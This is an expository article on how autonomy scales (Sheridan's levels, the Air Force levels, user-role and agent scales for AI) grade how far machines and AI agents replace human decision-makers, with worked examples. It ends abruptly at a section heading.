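# Measuring machine autonomy by how far a system replaces human decision-makers

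## What does it mean to measure autonomy by the replacement of human decision-makers?

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine can do its work without a person making its decisions. The term covers drones, factory robots and driverless vehicles, and more recently AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. People who build, buy and regulate these machines need a measure of autonomy to compare them. One family of measures, which we call replacement measures, rates a machine as more autonomous the more human decision-making it makes unnecessary.

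*Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems* states that as a system's autonomy rises, the user's involvement in running it falls in proportion, because more of the user's logic has moved into the system. In *Understanding "The Loop"*, a law-journal article on military drones, William Marra and Sonia McNeil (2013) similarly measure a machine's autonomy by how little it depends on humans while it works. They borrowed most of their vocabulary from engineers, hoping to give legislators something more exact than asking whether a human is "in the loop".

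### Replacement and self-government

In its older and quite different sense, autonomy means self-government. *Moral zombies* traces the word to the Greek for "self" and "law", and recounts Immanuel Kant's view that a person is autonomous because no outside authority has to dictate the demands of morality to him. Self-government in this sense requires an agent that can understand reasons and act on them. Marra and McNeil cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's own desires. Dworkin also complained that writers on the subject agreed on little except that autonomy is a feature of persons and that it is desirable.

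A replacement measure can be applied to things that are not persons, and a high score is not praise. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps a flat clean for a year without anyone touching it would score well, even though it has no standards of its own to live by. A conscript can still ask himself whether his orders are right, but he would score badly if his officers dictated his every move.

Confusing the two senses of "autonomy" causes problems where both apply at once. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* deals with robots that look after patients. In that setting, "autonomy" can mean the robot's independence from human instruction or the patient's control over his own life. Increasing the robot's autonomy may reduce the patient's, so a proposal to "increase autonomy" on a ward is unclear unless it specifies the robot's or the patient's.

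Anyone who scores a system by replacement has to specify whose decisions it replaces. The automatic lift replaced the attendant's decisions but not those of the passenger, who still picks the floor.

### The OODA loop, with a boulder in the road

Identifying which decisions a machine has taken over requires dividing decision-making into parts. Marra and McNeil use the OODA loop, a four-stage model (observe, orient, decide, act) that the American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd drew from the air battles of the Korean War. Boyd thought a pilot gained the advantage in a dogfight by making faster and more accurate decisions than his opponent and disrupting the opponent's own decision cycle. Engineers later found the model useful for machines. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied automation and robotics, used nearly the same four stages, which he called information acquisition, information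 analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

In Marra and McNeil's example, a man called Dave is walking down a road when he comes to a large boulder. He guesses its height and density and looks at the ground on either side (observe). He concludes that the boulder is too heavy to push and too tall to climb, and that there is open space to the left (orient). He could turn back, or risk injury by trying to climb it, but he chooses to go left (decide). Then he walks around it (act). All this may take him a moment, and he may hardly notice doing it.

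Now put a machine called Hal on the same road. Each stage becomes a separate engineering problem.

To observe, Hal needs sensors that detect the boulder and a field of view wide enough to include the land beside it. If the sensors miss the gap on the left, no later step in the loop can use it.

To orient, Hal has to combine many separate readings into one picture of its surroundings, and processing speed starts to matter. Dave draws his conclusions without slowing down, but Hal may have to slow down or stop while it computes. If it keeps moving and computes too slowly, it hits the rock.

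Marra and McNeil suspect that deciding is the hardest stage for a machine. The crudest version of Hal stops at any roadblock and calls its operator, the person who commands or supervises it. A better version has a stored manoeuvre in which it turns left ninety degrees, advances five feet and turns right. If its sensors still show an obstruction, it goes another five feet left and checks again, repeating this until the way is clear. A more advanced version would need to compare several routes and weigh safety against speed and efficiency.

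The actions a system can take depend on its body. Hal can't move the boulder without something like arms, and a wheeled rover can't jump over it. If Hal had rotors, it could fly over the boulder, which Dave can't do.

### Replacement at one stage and not the next

Since the four stages call for different equipment, a machine can replace a person at one stage and depend entirely on a person at another. The PackBot, a robot that American soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan to look for roadside bombs, carried a camera close to the suspicious object and sent back pictures. It did some of the observing and moving, but a soldier interpreted the pictures and chose which of the robot's tools to use. The Global Hawk surveillance drone, as Marra and McNeil described it in 2013, could take off at a click but could not pick out interesting places on its own and point its camera at them.

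*Understanding "The Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2012), a shorter version for a policy audience, gives the other worked example, a drone above a busy highway. The drone's camera gathers data on the cars, and how the drone should interpret that data depends on its job. Speed matters most for catching speeders, while sideways drift across the lanes matters most for catching drunk drivers. The drone or a person then has to choose whether to follow a car, pull it over or wait for more evidence. Drones of that time often lacked the software to process video on board, so people interpreted the data and made the choice.

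How much human decision-making a machine replaces depends on whether the phrase covers the whole loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or only the "decide" stage. If a machine observes, orients and acts alone but waits for a person to choose, it has replaced nothing on the narrow reading. That seems too strict, because the person chooses among options the machine has identified, and if it missed a gap beside a boulder, he will probably miss it too. But the broad reading also has a fault, because a machine could get three quarters of the points without making a single choice. It seems better to score the stages separately, as one eleven-level Air Force scale does.

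Even a stage-by-stage score applies to only one loop, and a machine runs through dozens or thousands of loops in a mission. A drone might choose its own flight path but leave every decision to fire a missile to its operator, and an average of the two scores would describe neither. The stages are also somewhat artificial. Engineers who use the four-stage model admit that it grossly oversimplifies, since the stages overlap in time and feed back into one another, and the line between orienting and deciding is partly a matter of convention.

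### Automation and autonomy

Marra and McNeil distinguish automation from autonomy by what the machine replaces. An automated machine takes over human actions, following a fixed procedure without a person at each step. An autonomous machine takes over the decisions as well. An aircraft with no pilot on board may still depend on people for its decisions, and Marra and McNeil classed the armed Predator drone of their day as automated. A pilot and two sensor operators still flew it from the ground, and the operation took 82 people, including support staff.

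They use "automated" a bit loosely at the low end of the scale. They apply it to SWORDS, an armed ground robot whose operator steered, aimed and fired it by remote control, although remote control automates hardly anything. They also describe a machine as "more automated" the more commands it needs. The categories are clearer if they are defined by when a person makes the decision. Under remote control, a person decides each step during the work. Under automation, a person decided beforehand, when writing the procedure. An autonomous machine selects its action during the work, and no one has settled in advance what that action will be.

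Hal's stored detour shows why there is still no sharp line. With the detour installed, Hal gets round the boulder without calling the operator, who no longer has a decision to make. But a programmer made one instead, months earlier, for boulders in general. Now suppose the programmer adds routines for ditches and fallen trees, then a rule for ranking routes by risk, then software that adjusts the ranking after each trip. No single addition turns Hal into a different kind of thing, but by the end it would be strange to say that the programmer decided what Hal does at this particular boulder. *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques* describes the same shift in control engineering, where intelligent control moves work from the system's designer to the system itself. Marra and McNeil allow that what people call autonomy may be many layers of refined automation,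 which begin to look different in kind as the operator becomes less involved. So they place machines along a spectrum, with a welding robot in a car plant near one end and an imagined drone that finds, identifies and kills an enemy unaided near the other.

*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people and machines working together, goes further and argues that the distinction depends on the human observer. It holds that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, and that people credit them with goals when they cannot see what determines the machines' actions. This may well be right about how people talk, but as a measure it would have the odd result that Hal lost autonomy whenever its operator read the code. A replacement measure avoids this problem because an operator who understands Hal perfectly is still not steering it.

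Marra and McNeil also quote a much stronger criterion, that autonomous entities set and pursue their own goals. This returns to the idea of autonomy as self-government, and their own example does not rely on it, since a person has given Hal its destination in every version of the story. They mention only that a system close to full autonomy might have the authority to change its ends as well as its means.

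### Four sub-tests

Nobody can observe "decision-making made unnecessary" directly, so anyone who wants a score needs narrower questions that an engineer could answer. Four of these sub-tests recur:

- The option set: does the machine work out possible courses of action, or only pick from a list that somebody gave it?
- Operator interaction frequency: how often must a person act for the machine to complete its task?
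- Tolerance for environmental uncertainty: across what range of unfamiliar or changing conditions does the machine still work?
- Assertiveness: how far does the machine change its plan to complete the task without asking a person?

Marra and McNeil base their account on operator interaction, environmental uncertainty and assertiveness, which they shorten to independence, adaptability and discretion. They took all three from *Requirements-Driven Autonomous System Test Design*, an engineering paper by Troy Jones and Mitch Leammukda of the Draper Laboratory on how to test autonomous systems so that people can trust them. Jones and Leammukda had observed that there are as many definitions of an autonomous system as there are papers defining one. They thought all these definitions were incomplete, and proposed describing machines by common sets of traits instead.

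Other sources raise the question of whether a system creates its own options. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* quotes a definition that requires an autonomous system to "independently compose and select among different courses of action", so selecting alone is not enough. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) likewise describes systems that extrapolate possible actions from a model of the world rather than choosing from a predefined list.

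### Capability and authority

A score on any of these can change while the machine stays the same. Suppose Hal can get round the boulder, but its operator has set a rule that it must stop at every obstacle and wait for permission to leave the road. On a mile with one boulder, the operator has to step in once. If he removes the rule, he doesn't have to step in at all, and Hal's score goes up even though its sensors and motors haven't changed.

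The rule changed Hal's authority, meaning what its operator permits it to do alone, but not its capability, meaning what it is able to do alone. Operators of real machines can also switch between levels of authority. Marra and McNeil describe the Aegis naval defence system as having four modes, from one in which a human decides when and what to shoot to one in which the system may fire without prior approval to save the ship. They would like the law to use the difference between authority and capability, for instance by requiring human approval for every shot even from a machine that could fire without it. Wider authority need not put a machine beyond human control. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that automation makes human intervention unnecessary without making control impossible.

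Jones and Leammukda, whom Marra and McNeil quote, called a system's autonomy "entirely controllable by the customer and the development team". That is true of reducing autonomy, since a customer can always take authority away from a capable machine. But giving an incapable machine more authority does not make it able to do the work.

People disagree about how to score a machine whose authority exceeds its capability, such as a Hal with no working sensors sent across a quarry with nobody watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and grade an agent by the role it leaves its user, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent with few tools and no supervision therefore has high autonomy, while one with many tools that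 keeps checking with its user has low autonomy. The blind Hal is very autonomous by that standard. Marra and McNeil would score it close to zero, because they measure autonomy by how little interaction a machine needs to perform its mission *successfully*.

Their approach fits a replacement measure better, since a person who is merely absent has not become unnecessary. Feng and colleagues' grading is still more useful to somebody worried about harm, because an agent with wide permissions can do damage whether or not it is good at its job. The choice also affects what counts as evidence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and argues that these are insufficient without a measure of how much user involvement the agent requests. A benchmark result is evidence of how much an operator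 could safely hand over to an agent, but finding out how much the operator has actually handed over requires checking the agent's permissions.

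## How do scales grade the share of decisions a machine takes over?

People who rate a machine's autonomy usually place it on a scale of levels that runs from a person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. Engineers have produced many of these scales, and the best known comes from a report on undersea robots.

### Sheridan's ten levels

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms. They looked particularly at supervisory control, in which a person instructs and monitors a partly autonomous machine instead of steering every movement. They proposed their levels of automation to counter the view that a system was either automated or not, which was popular at the time, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*.

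Engineers now mostly cite a reworded version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Suppose a remotely controlled submarine comes across a leaking valve on a pipeline. The ten levels would then work like this:

1. The computer offers no help. The operator works out what to do about the valve and does it.
2. The computer lists all the courses of action, such as closing the valve, clamping the pipe or leaving the leak for a repair crew.
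3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one of them, say closing the valve.
5. The computer closes the valve if the operator approves.
6. The computer announces that it will close the valve and allows the operator a limited time to veto this.
7. The computer closes the valve and then always tells the operator.
8. The computer closes the valve and tells the operator only if he asks.
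9. The computer closes the valve and tells the operator only if it decides that he should know.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the operator.

The machine takes over its first decision at level 6. Up to level 5, the valve stays open until the operator agrees to close it. From level 6 onwards, the computer closes it unless he objects in time. If he has fallen asleep, the pipe therefore keeps leaking at level 5 but not at level 6. Military writers draw roughly the same line when they distinguish a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop". Marra and McNeil quote a 2009 Air Force plan forecasting that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions.

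The computer has some influence on the choice well before level 6. At level 3 it has already discarded some of the options, so a replacement measure should arguably count this as partial replacement, even though the person still makes the final choice.

The operator's control at level 6 varies widely with how long he has to veto the computer's decision. With an hour, he has nearly as much control as at level 5, provided he is paying attention, but with half a second he has effectively no more than at level 7. The 1978 wording allowed the operator plenty of time to stop the computer, while the 2000 wording allows only a restricted time.

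### Rating each stage separately

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. They leave out how the submarine found the leak and worked out that the valve was the cause. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore used Sheridan's four stages, which nearly match the OODA loop, and proposed that designers choose a level for each stage.

"High" and "low" mean something different at each stage. When acquiring information, a machine at a low level might sweep a sensor back and forth. At a middle level it might highlight the readings that look important, and at a high level it filters out the rest, so the operator never sees them. When analysing information, a fairly simple machine projects a trend, as when a display shows where an aircraft will be in a few minutes. A more advanced one combines many variables into a single value. Sheridan's levels apply to the decision stage.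 For the action stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used the example of a photocopier, which may leave the user to sort the pages by hand or may sort, collate and staple them itself.

On this model, the submarine could rate high at acquiring information and at acting, because it filters its own sonar data and turns the valve with its own arm, but level 4 at deciding. A designer might want that combination. Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a design tool. In their procedure, the designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers whether the people involved will have too much to do, lose track of the situation, trust the machine too readily or forget how to do the job themselves. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and adjusts the levels. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues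 were comfortable with a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, but more cautious about automating risky decisions.

They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". This makes it awkward to talk about the "share" of decisions a machine takes over, because the word implies a fixed stock of decisions to divide up. At level 6, the operator no longer decides whether to close the valve, but he must now decide whether to interrupt the computer before the time runs out, and he may well find that harder. So a level on Sheridan's scale identifies who makes a particular decision, not how much deciding the operator still does in a day.

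### The Air Force scale, with one drone worked through

The US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a similar measure for unmanned aircraft, and a team there took on the problem in 2002, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The resulting scale has eleven levels, numbered 0 to 10, and each level has a separate description for each stage of the OODA loop. The entries for observing and deciding are shortened below.

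| Level | Name | Observe | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remotely piloted vehicle | Senses its own attitude and carries a nose camera | The remote pilot decides |
| 1 | Preplanned mission | Has preloaded mission data and navigation sensors | Follows preprogrammed mission and abort plans |
| 2 | Changeable mission | Senses its own condition | Runs stored or uploaded plans as conditions change |
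| 3 | Robust response to faults and events | Keeps a history and models of its own condition | Compares its condition with what the mission requires, and turns back if it falls short |
| 4 | Adaptation to faults and events | Receives data from allied craft | Replans its route when an event requires it |
| 5 | Multi-vehicle coordination | Detects other craft with its own sensors, supplemented by outside data | Replans for current and predicted conditions, and avoids collisions |
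| 6 | Multi-vehicle cooperation | Senses at long range | Plans routes jointly with its group |
| 7 | Battlespace knowledge | Tracks and predicts the movements of others within a limited range and time | Plans its own tasks to meet the group's goals |
| 8 | Battlespace cognisance | Infers the intentions of nearby friends and enemies | Plans tactics with its group and chooses targets of opportunity |
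| 9 | Swarm cognisance | Infers intentions across the battlespace | Sets its own tactical goals and chooses tactical targets |
| 10 | Fully autonomous | Is aware of everything in the battlespace | Is capable of total independence |

An imaginary patrol drone can be graded separately on observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Its sensors follow every aircraft and vehicle within a few miles, and its software predicts where each will be in the next few minutes, which puts it at level 7 for observing. It is at level 4 for orienting because it diagnoses its own faults in flight and compensates for most of them, but people on the ground have to give it a tactical plan. If a storm blocks its route, it works out a new one without calling anyone, so it is also at level 4 for deciding. It can't set its own tasks, and it doesn't choose what to look at. It is at level 4 for acting because it carries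 out the assigned plan by itself while keeping a few hundred yards from other aircraft.

The ratings are 7, 4, 4 and 4, which average 4.75. A second drone might hardly see anything for itself and rely on data from other aircraft, but plan ahead well and work smoothly in a group. Its ratings might be 4, 4, 5 and 6, which also average 4.75. The first drone would be better for finding a lost hiker and the second for flying in formation, but a buyer who saw only the average couldn't tell them apart. Reporting the lowest rating instead wouldn't help, since both drones would get a 4.

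The Air Force scale also measures different things at different levels. The lower levels are mostly about coping with faults and changes of plan. From level 5 the scale is mostly about working with other vehicles, and from level 7 about understanding a battle. A single crop-spraying drone that hadn't needed its farmer's help in three years would struggle to get past the middle of the scale, because it has no group to cooperate with and no enemy whose intentions it could infer. The higher levels therefore measure military usefulness as well as the replacement of human decisions. A NASA programme that planned high-altitude science flights found the levels too numerous and too nuanced for its missions.

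Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers proposed a more general framework for robots in 2014. They divided a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting, and described ten levels by whether the person, the robot or both handled each part. At one level, assisted teleoperation, a person drives the robot, but the robot steers away if it gets too close to an obstacle. At another, batch processing, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out.

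Their most useful addition is a distinction that none of Sheridan's levels captures, based on who starts an interaction. Under "shared control with human initiative", the robot does the job while a person watches its progress and steps in if it seems to be struggling. Under "shared control with robot initiative", the robot calls for help when it has trouble. Both divide sensing, planning and acting in the same way, but under robot initiative the person can do something else instead of watching, so the robot needs less of his attention.

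### Two scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five user roles with an imagined agent that has the same tools and gets the same request at every level. The user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an "operator", in the narrower than usual sense of someone who directs the work himself. He plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries when he opens a browser or code when he starts analysing data. At level 2 he is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, he edits it directly, they divide the tasks, and he can take over the agent's work at any time.

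At level 3, the user becomes a consultant. He can pause the agent, comment on its work and request changes, but he may have no way to take control or freely edit what it produces. At level 4, he is an approver. The agent shows him its plan without asking for comments, and contacts him only if it gets stuck, needs something like a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, he is an observer who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. In 2025, Feng and colleagues thought the label "copilot" suited level 1 and classed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at level 2.

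Level 4 on this scale covers several of Sheridan's levels. For a consequential action the agent waits for approval, as at Sheridan's level 5. But it chooses sources and datasets without asking, which is closer to his level 7 or 8. This seems a reasonable way to describe an agent that makes many small choices and a few big ones, though the developers of two level 4 agents could differ a lot in what they count as consequential.

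Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapt the six levels that engineers use for driverless cars. They call whoever directs the agent the "principal", usually a person or group but sometimes another AI system. At A.0 the agent can act only as its principal dictates. At A.1 it can do one automated task, and at A.2 a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it can do everything without oversight.

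A hypothetical coding agent fixes bugs for a software company. When a programmer gives it a bug report, it reads the code, finds the fault, and writes and tests a fix without asking anyone, but it needs the programmer's approval before it adds the fix to the company's product. On Feng and colleagues' scale it is at level 4, because the programmer is an approver. It has a compatible rating of A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because it does most of the work alone and a person makes the critical decision.

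The two scales rate the agent differently when the company changes its rules. Suppose the company lets the agent add fixes that affect only the documentation without approval, but still requires approval for everything else. The agent can now do the whole job by itself in certain circumstances, so it moves up to A.4. It stays at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the programmer still approves the consequential changes.

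Suppose instead that the company keeps the original approval rule and tells the agent to discuss its plan with the programmer before writing any code. The programmer is now a consultant, so the agent drops to level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which depends on how the agent and its user interact. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on the range of tasks and circumstances an agent can handle alone. The agent stays at A.3 on that scale because it still does most of the work independently and relies on a person for the critical decisions.

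The user-role scale also has a gap near the top. If the company drops the approval rule but the programmer can still message the agent while it works, he is no longer an approver, since the agent doesn't need his approval. He isn't an observer either, because the only input a user can give at level 5 is to switch the agent off. People might well want an agent that doesn't need approval but still accepts input.

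Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level, which they call an assisted evaluation. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester runs it again with a user who can only approve or reject its actions, then keeps increasing the user's involvement one level at a time until the agent passes. This takes up to five rounds, so they suggest saving money by starting at the level the tester expects.

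However, the test doesn't quite fit their definition, which keeps autonomy separate from capability. The test finds the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed, and this depends heavily on capability. The blind, unsupervised Hal is at level 5 by the definition. In the test, it would fail every round until a person was doing nearly all the work, which would put it around level 1. So the test comes closer than the definition to measuring how far a system replaces human decision-makers.

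### How much a level can tell anyone

All these scales rank machines, but the gaps between neighbouring levels aren't equal. On Sheridan's scale, moving from level 4 to level 5 changes who carries out the action. Moving from 5 to 6 changes what happens if the operator does nothing, which matters far more. Moving from 8 to 9 changes only the conditions under which the operator gets a report.

Averages of these levels are unreliable, even within a single stage, because the levels only record an order, and other numbers in the same order would work just as well. Suppose one warehouse has a robot at level 1 and another at level 9, while a second warehouse has two robots at level 4. The first warehouse has the higher average level, at 5 compared with 4. Now say that a level 1 robot saves its operator no hours of decision-making a day, a level 4 robot saves six and a level 9 robot saves eight.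 Ranked by average hours saved, the same two warehouses switch places, with four hours for the first and six for the second.

Sheridan's upper levels also mix the question of who decides with the question of whether the operator is told. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer makes the same decision about the valve and carries it out in the same way. The levels differ only in whether the operator hears about it, so a pure replacement measure would give all three the same score. There is some reason to distinguish them, since an operator must know the valve is shut to reopen it. But this concerns his ability to correct the machine, and it would be clearer to record it separately.

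Some researchers doubt that levels are much use for predicting how people will behave around a machine. In a response to a paper by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on the stages of human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, so the models' predictions don't match real-life observations. If they are right, a designer can't conclude from a "level 6" label that the operator will be alert enough to use the veto. This is a serious problem for the design procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues, which relies on predicting how each level will affect people, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to describe how a machine and its operator divide the work.

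The usual defence of the scales, that they never had to be precise, is fair for the 1978 list but doesn't cover the 2000 version, which was offered as a basis for design decisions. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* mentions critics who complained that Sheridan and Verplank gave no guidance on how to use their levels in design. It replies that the original report was never meant to give any, and that it was enough to show that there was something between manual and automatic.

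A better defence of scales is how regulators might use them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that without any gradations, a regulator may apply the same standard to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones without enough oversight. Even a rough sorting would help with that. Feng and colleagues go further and propose "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it stays at or below, say, level 3. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. Such a ceiling needs only the order of the levels. The gaps between them don't have to be equal, because nobody is adding the levels up.

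Levels also make it easier to aim for partial autonomy. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, published by a NATO headquarters, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez show that high autonomy isn't desirable for many tasks, and that combining human and machine control works best. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly think nobody should aim for A.5 unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want.

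A regulator shouldn't assume that a lower level means a lower risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that can do so only if its user approves. If approval takes one click, the two agents are about equally risky. Feng and colleagues also worry that users will stop paying attention and approve everything. The agent would then keep its level 4 rating even though the user's approval had become a formality.

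The user may not know which role he has. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response. A certificate that rates an agent at level 2 wouldn't protect users like these, because a level 2 agent is safe only if the user knows he is supposed to collaborate with it.

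## Is it enough to choose from a given list, or must the machine produce new options?

At levels 2 to 4 of Sheridan's scale, the computer lists the operator's options, narrows them down and recommends one. The scale takes no account of where the list came from. A submarine's computer responding to a leaking valve might look up its options in a table that an engineer wrote in advance, or it might work out from the layout of the pipes that closing two valves upstream would isolate the leak. Both computers would get the same level, although the second did work that a person would otherwise have had to do.

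The selection standard requires only that a machine choose by itself from a set of options that somebody fixed in advance. People who want to give credit for coming up with options apply a stricter generation standard, which requires the machine to produce options that nobody listed. A thermostat barely meets the selection standard, since it chooses between heating and not heating, but it fails the generation standard because it can't produce another option, such as closing the window.

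### What lawyers and the Pentagon ask for

The selection standard suits some purposes well. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, defines an autonomous weapon as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" on the basis of information it has gathered and "preprogrammed constraints". Her list of such weapons already in service includes sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and against what. These mines produce no new options, but Crootof wrote her definition for the debate over banning autonomous weapons, where the central issue is whether a person must act before the weapon uses lethal force on a specific target, however many options the weapon has.

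Her legal argument also depends on the lenient standard. She reasons that armed forces already use autonomous weapons lawfully, so the whole class can't be inherently unlawful. If autonomy required producing new options, the mines would no longer count as autonomous weapons, and she would lose much of her evidence. She accepts that other fields may need definitions that stress other attributes.

The US Department of Defense has used both standards, or something close to them. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2011) called an autonomous system "self-directed" because it chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that people have set. A machine could arguably do that from a list. The department's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a working group on testing autonomous systems, uses a stricter definition taken from an Air Force laboratory. Under this definition,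 an automated system may run with little or no operator involvement but performs only the specific actions its designers gave it, while an autonomous system can also respond to "situations that were not pre-programmed or anticipated" before deployment.

The definition has a gap, though, because it requires new situations but not new options. A robot that stops whenever it senses something it can't classify responds to every unanticipated situation, but always in the same way. A delivery planner might face the same streets and parcels as yesterday and find a quicker route that nobody had considered. The working group contrasts "rule-based" with "decision-based" responses, which suggests that it wouldn't have counted the robot's stopping as a decision. But it doesn't explain what makes a response decision-based.

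### An experiment that separated generating from selecting

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested whether it matters who generates the options and who selects one. They divided control of a system into four functions (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it) and gave each to the person, the computer or both. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, which used ten combinations, or levels. The person and the computer shared the monitoring at levels 2 to 9, so the table leaves that function out.

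| Level | Name | Generates options | Selects one | Implements it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 | Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 | Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 | Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7 | Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
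| 8 | Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

None of the ten levels has a person write all the options and the computer choose one. Level 8 comes closest. Level 7 is closer to the reverse, since the computer writes the options and the person has to pick one.

Thirty university students used a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes, got no credit for partly eliminated boxes, and lost points for boxes that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the student, the computer or both had to plan which to tackle.

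Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions to test the student's situation awareness, meaning how well they perceived and understood the state of the task and could predict what would happen next. The experimenters also measured how many boxes the students dealt with, how many boxes reached the centre, how quickly students recovered after a failure, and their workload.

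While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plan. They dealt with fewer at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where the computer joined in the planning. Endsley and Kaber found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both came up with plans than when either did so alone. It made little difference who selected the plan. Students at level 7, who chose from the computer's plans, did about as well as those at level 9, where the computer both made the plans and chose one.

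The levels rank differently when judged by the number of missed boxes. Students missed the most under manual control and the fewest at levels 7 and 8, where the computer wrote the plans or helped to write them. A chemical plant manager who mainly fears an overlooked alarm might therefore choose a different level from someone who wants as much work done as possible.

The ranking changed again when the computer failed, and level 3 went from one of the best arrangements to one of the worst. At levels 3 and 8, students lined up boxes in advance for the computer to process. After a failure, they were slower to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future boxes and had stopped attending to the current state of the screen. Students who still helped carry out the plan recovered better.

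The students also understood their priorities and progress better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made the selection or shared in it. Many readers will find this surprising, since choosing ought to keep a person engaged. Kaber and Endsley attribute the result to students having less time to look at the boxes when they had to choose as well as plan. Workload was also lower when the computer selected.

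These results are a good reason to score generating and selecting separately, since automating each had different effects. They don't show which is the larger part of a decision. The task was also small, and the computer's plans were presumably all ways of dealing with the same familiar boxes, so even level 10 produced nothing that would have surprised its designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies, want research of this kind to move from constrained artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

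### New to whom?

An option can be new in at least three senses. It may be new to the operator, new to the designer, or absent from any list stored in the machine, and it can easily be new in one sense but not in another.

Suppose a ship's computer recommends a repair from a stored manual that its designer wrote and the engineer on duty never read. The repair is new to the engineer but not to the designer. A pocket calculator that multiplies two long numbers gives an answer that is on no stored list, but its designer knew exactly what sort of answer it would give. If a designer loads a million recipes into a kitchen robot without reading them, and the robot picks one that surprises her, the recipe is new to her even though the robot only selected it.

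A route planner shows how far an option can be from any list and still not be very new. Imagine a town laid out as a 10-by-10 grid of points. The planner has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, and it may move only right or up. Every route takes 18 moves, nine to the right and nine up, so the routes differ only in which nine of the 18 moves go right. The number of routes is

18! / (9! × 9!) = 48,620

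Nobody has to list these routes. If each of the 180 stretches of street between neighbouring points has a travel time, the planner can work out how long it takes to reach each point from the left and from below, and keep the quicker time. Only 81 points can be reached both ways, so the planner finds the fastest of all 48,620 routes after 81 comparisons.

That route is not on any stored list, and it is probably new to the driver. The designer may never have seen it either, but she could have said beforehand, without working out any particular route, that every possible one would have 18 moves and never go left or down.

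Whether the planner is generating or selecting also depends on the level of description. At each corner it picks from a list of two moves, and after 18 picks it has generated a route.

A larger option set doesn't make the options newer. If the planner may move in all four directions without visiting any point twice, it has about 41 billion billion routes, but one short rule still produces all of them. Novelty is easier to judge when the rule fails. Suppose roadworks leave only one way through the town, and it includes a step back to the left. The original planner reports that there is no route, because that step was never in its option set. If it proposed the step anyway, or suggested asking the road crew to move a barrier, its designer would have good reason to be surprised.

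### Isn't every program pre-programmed?

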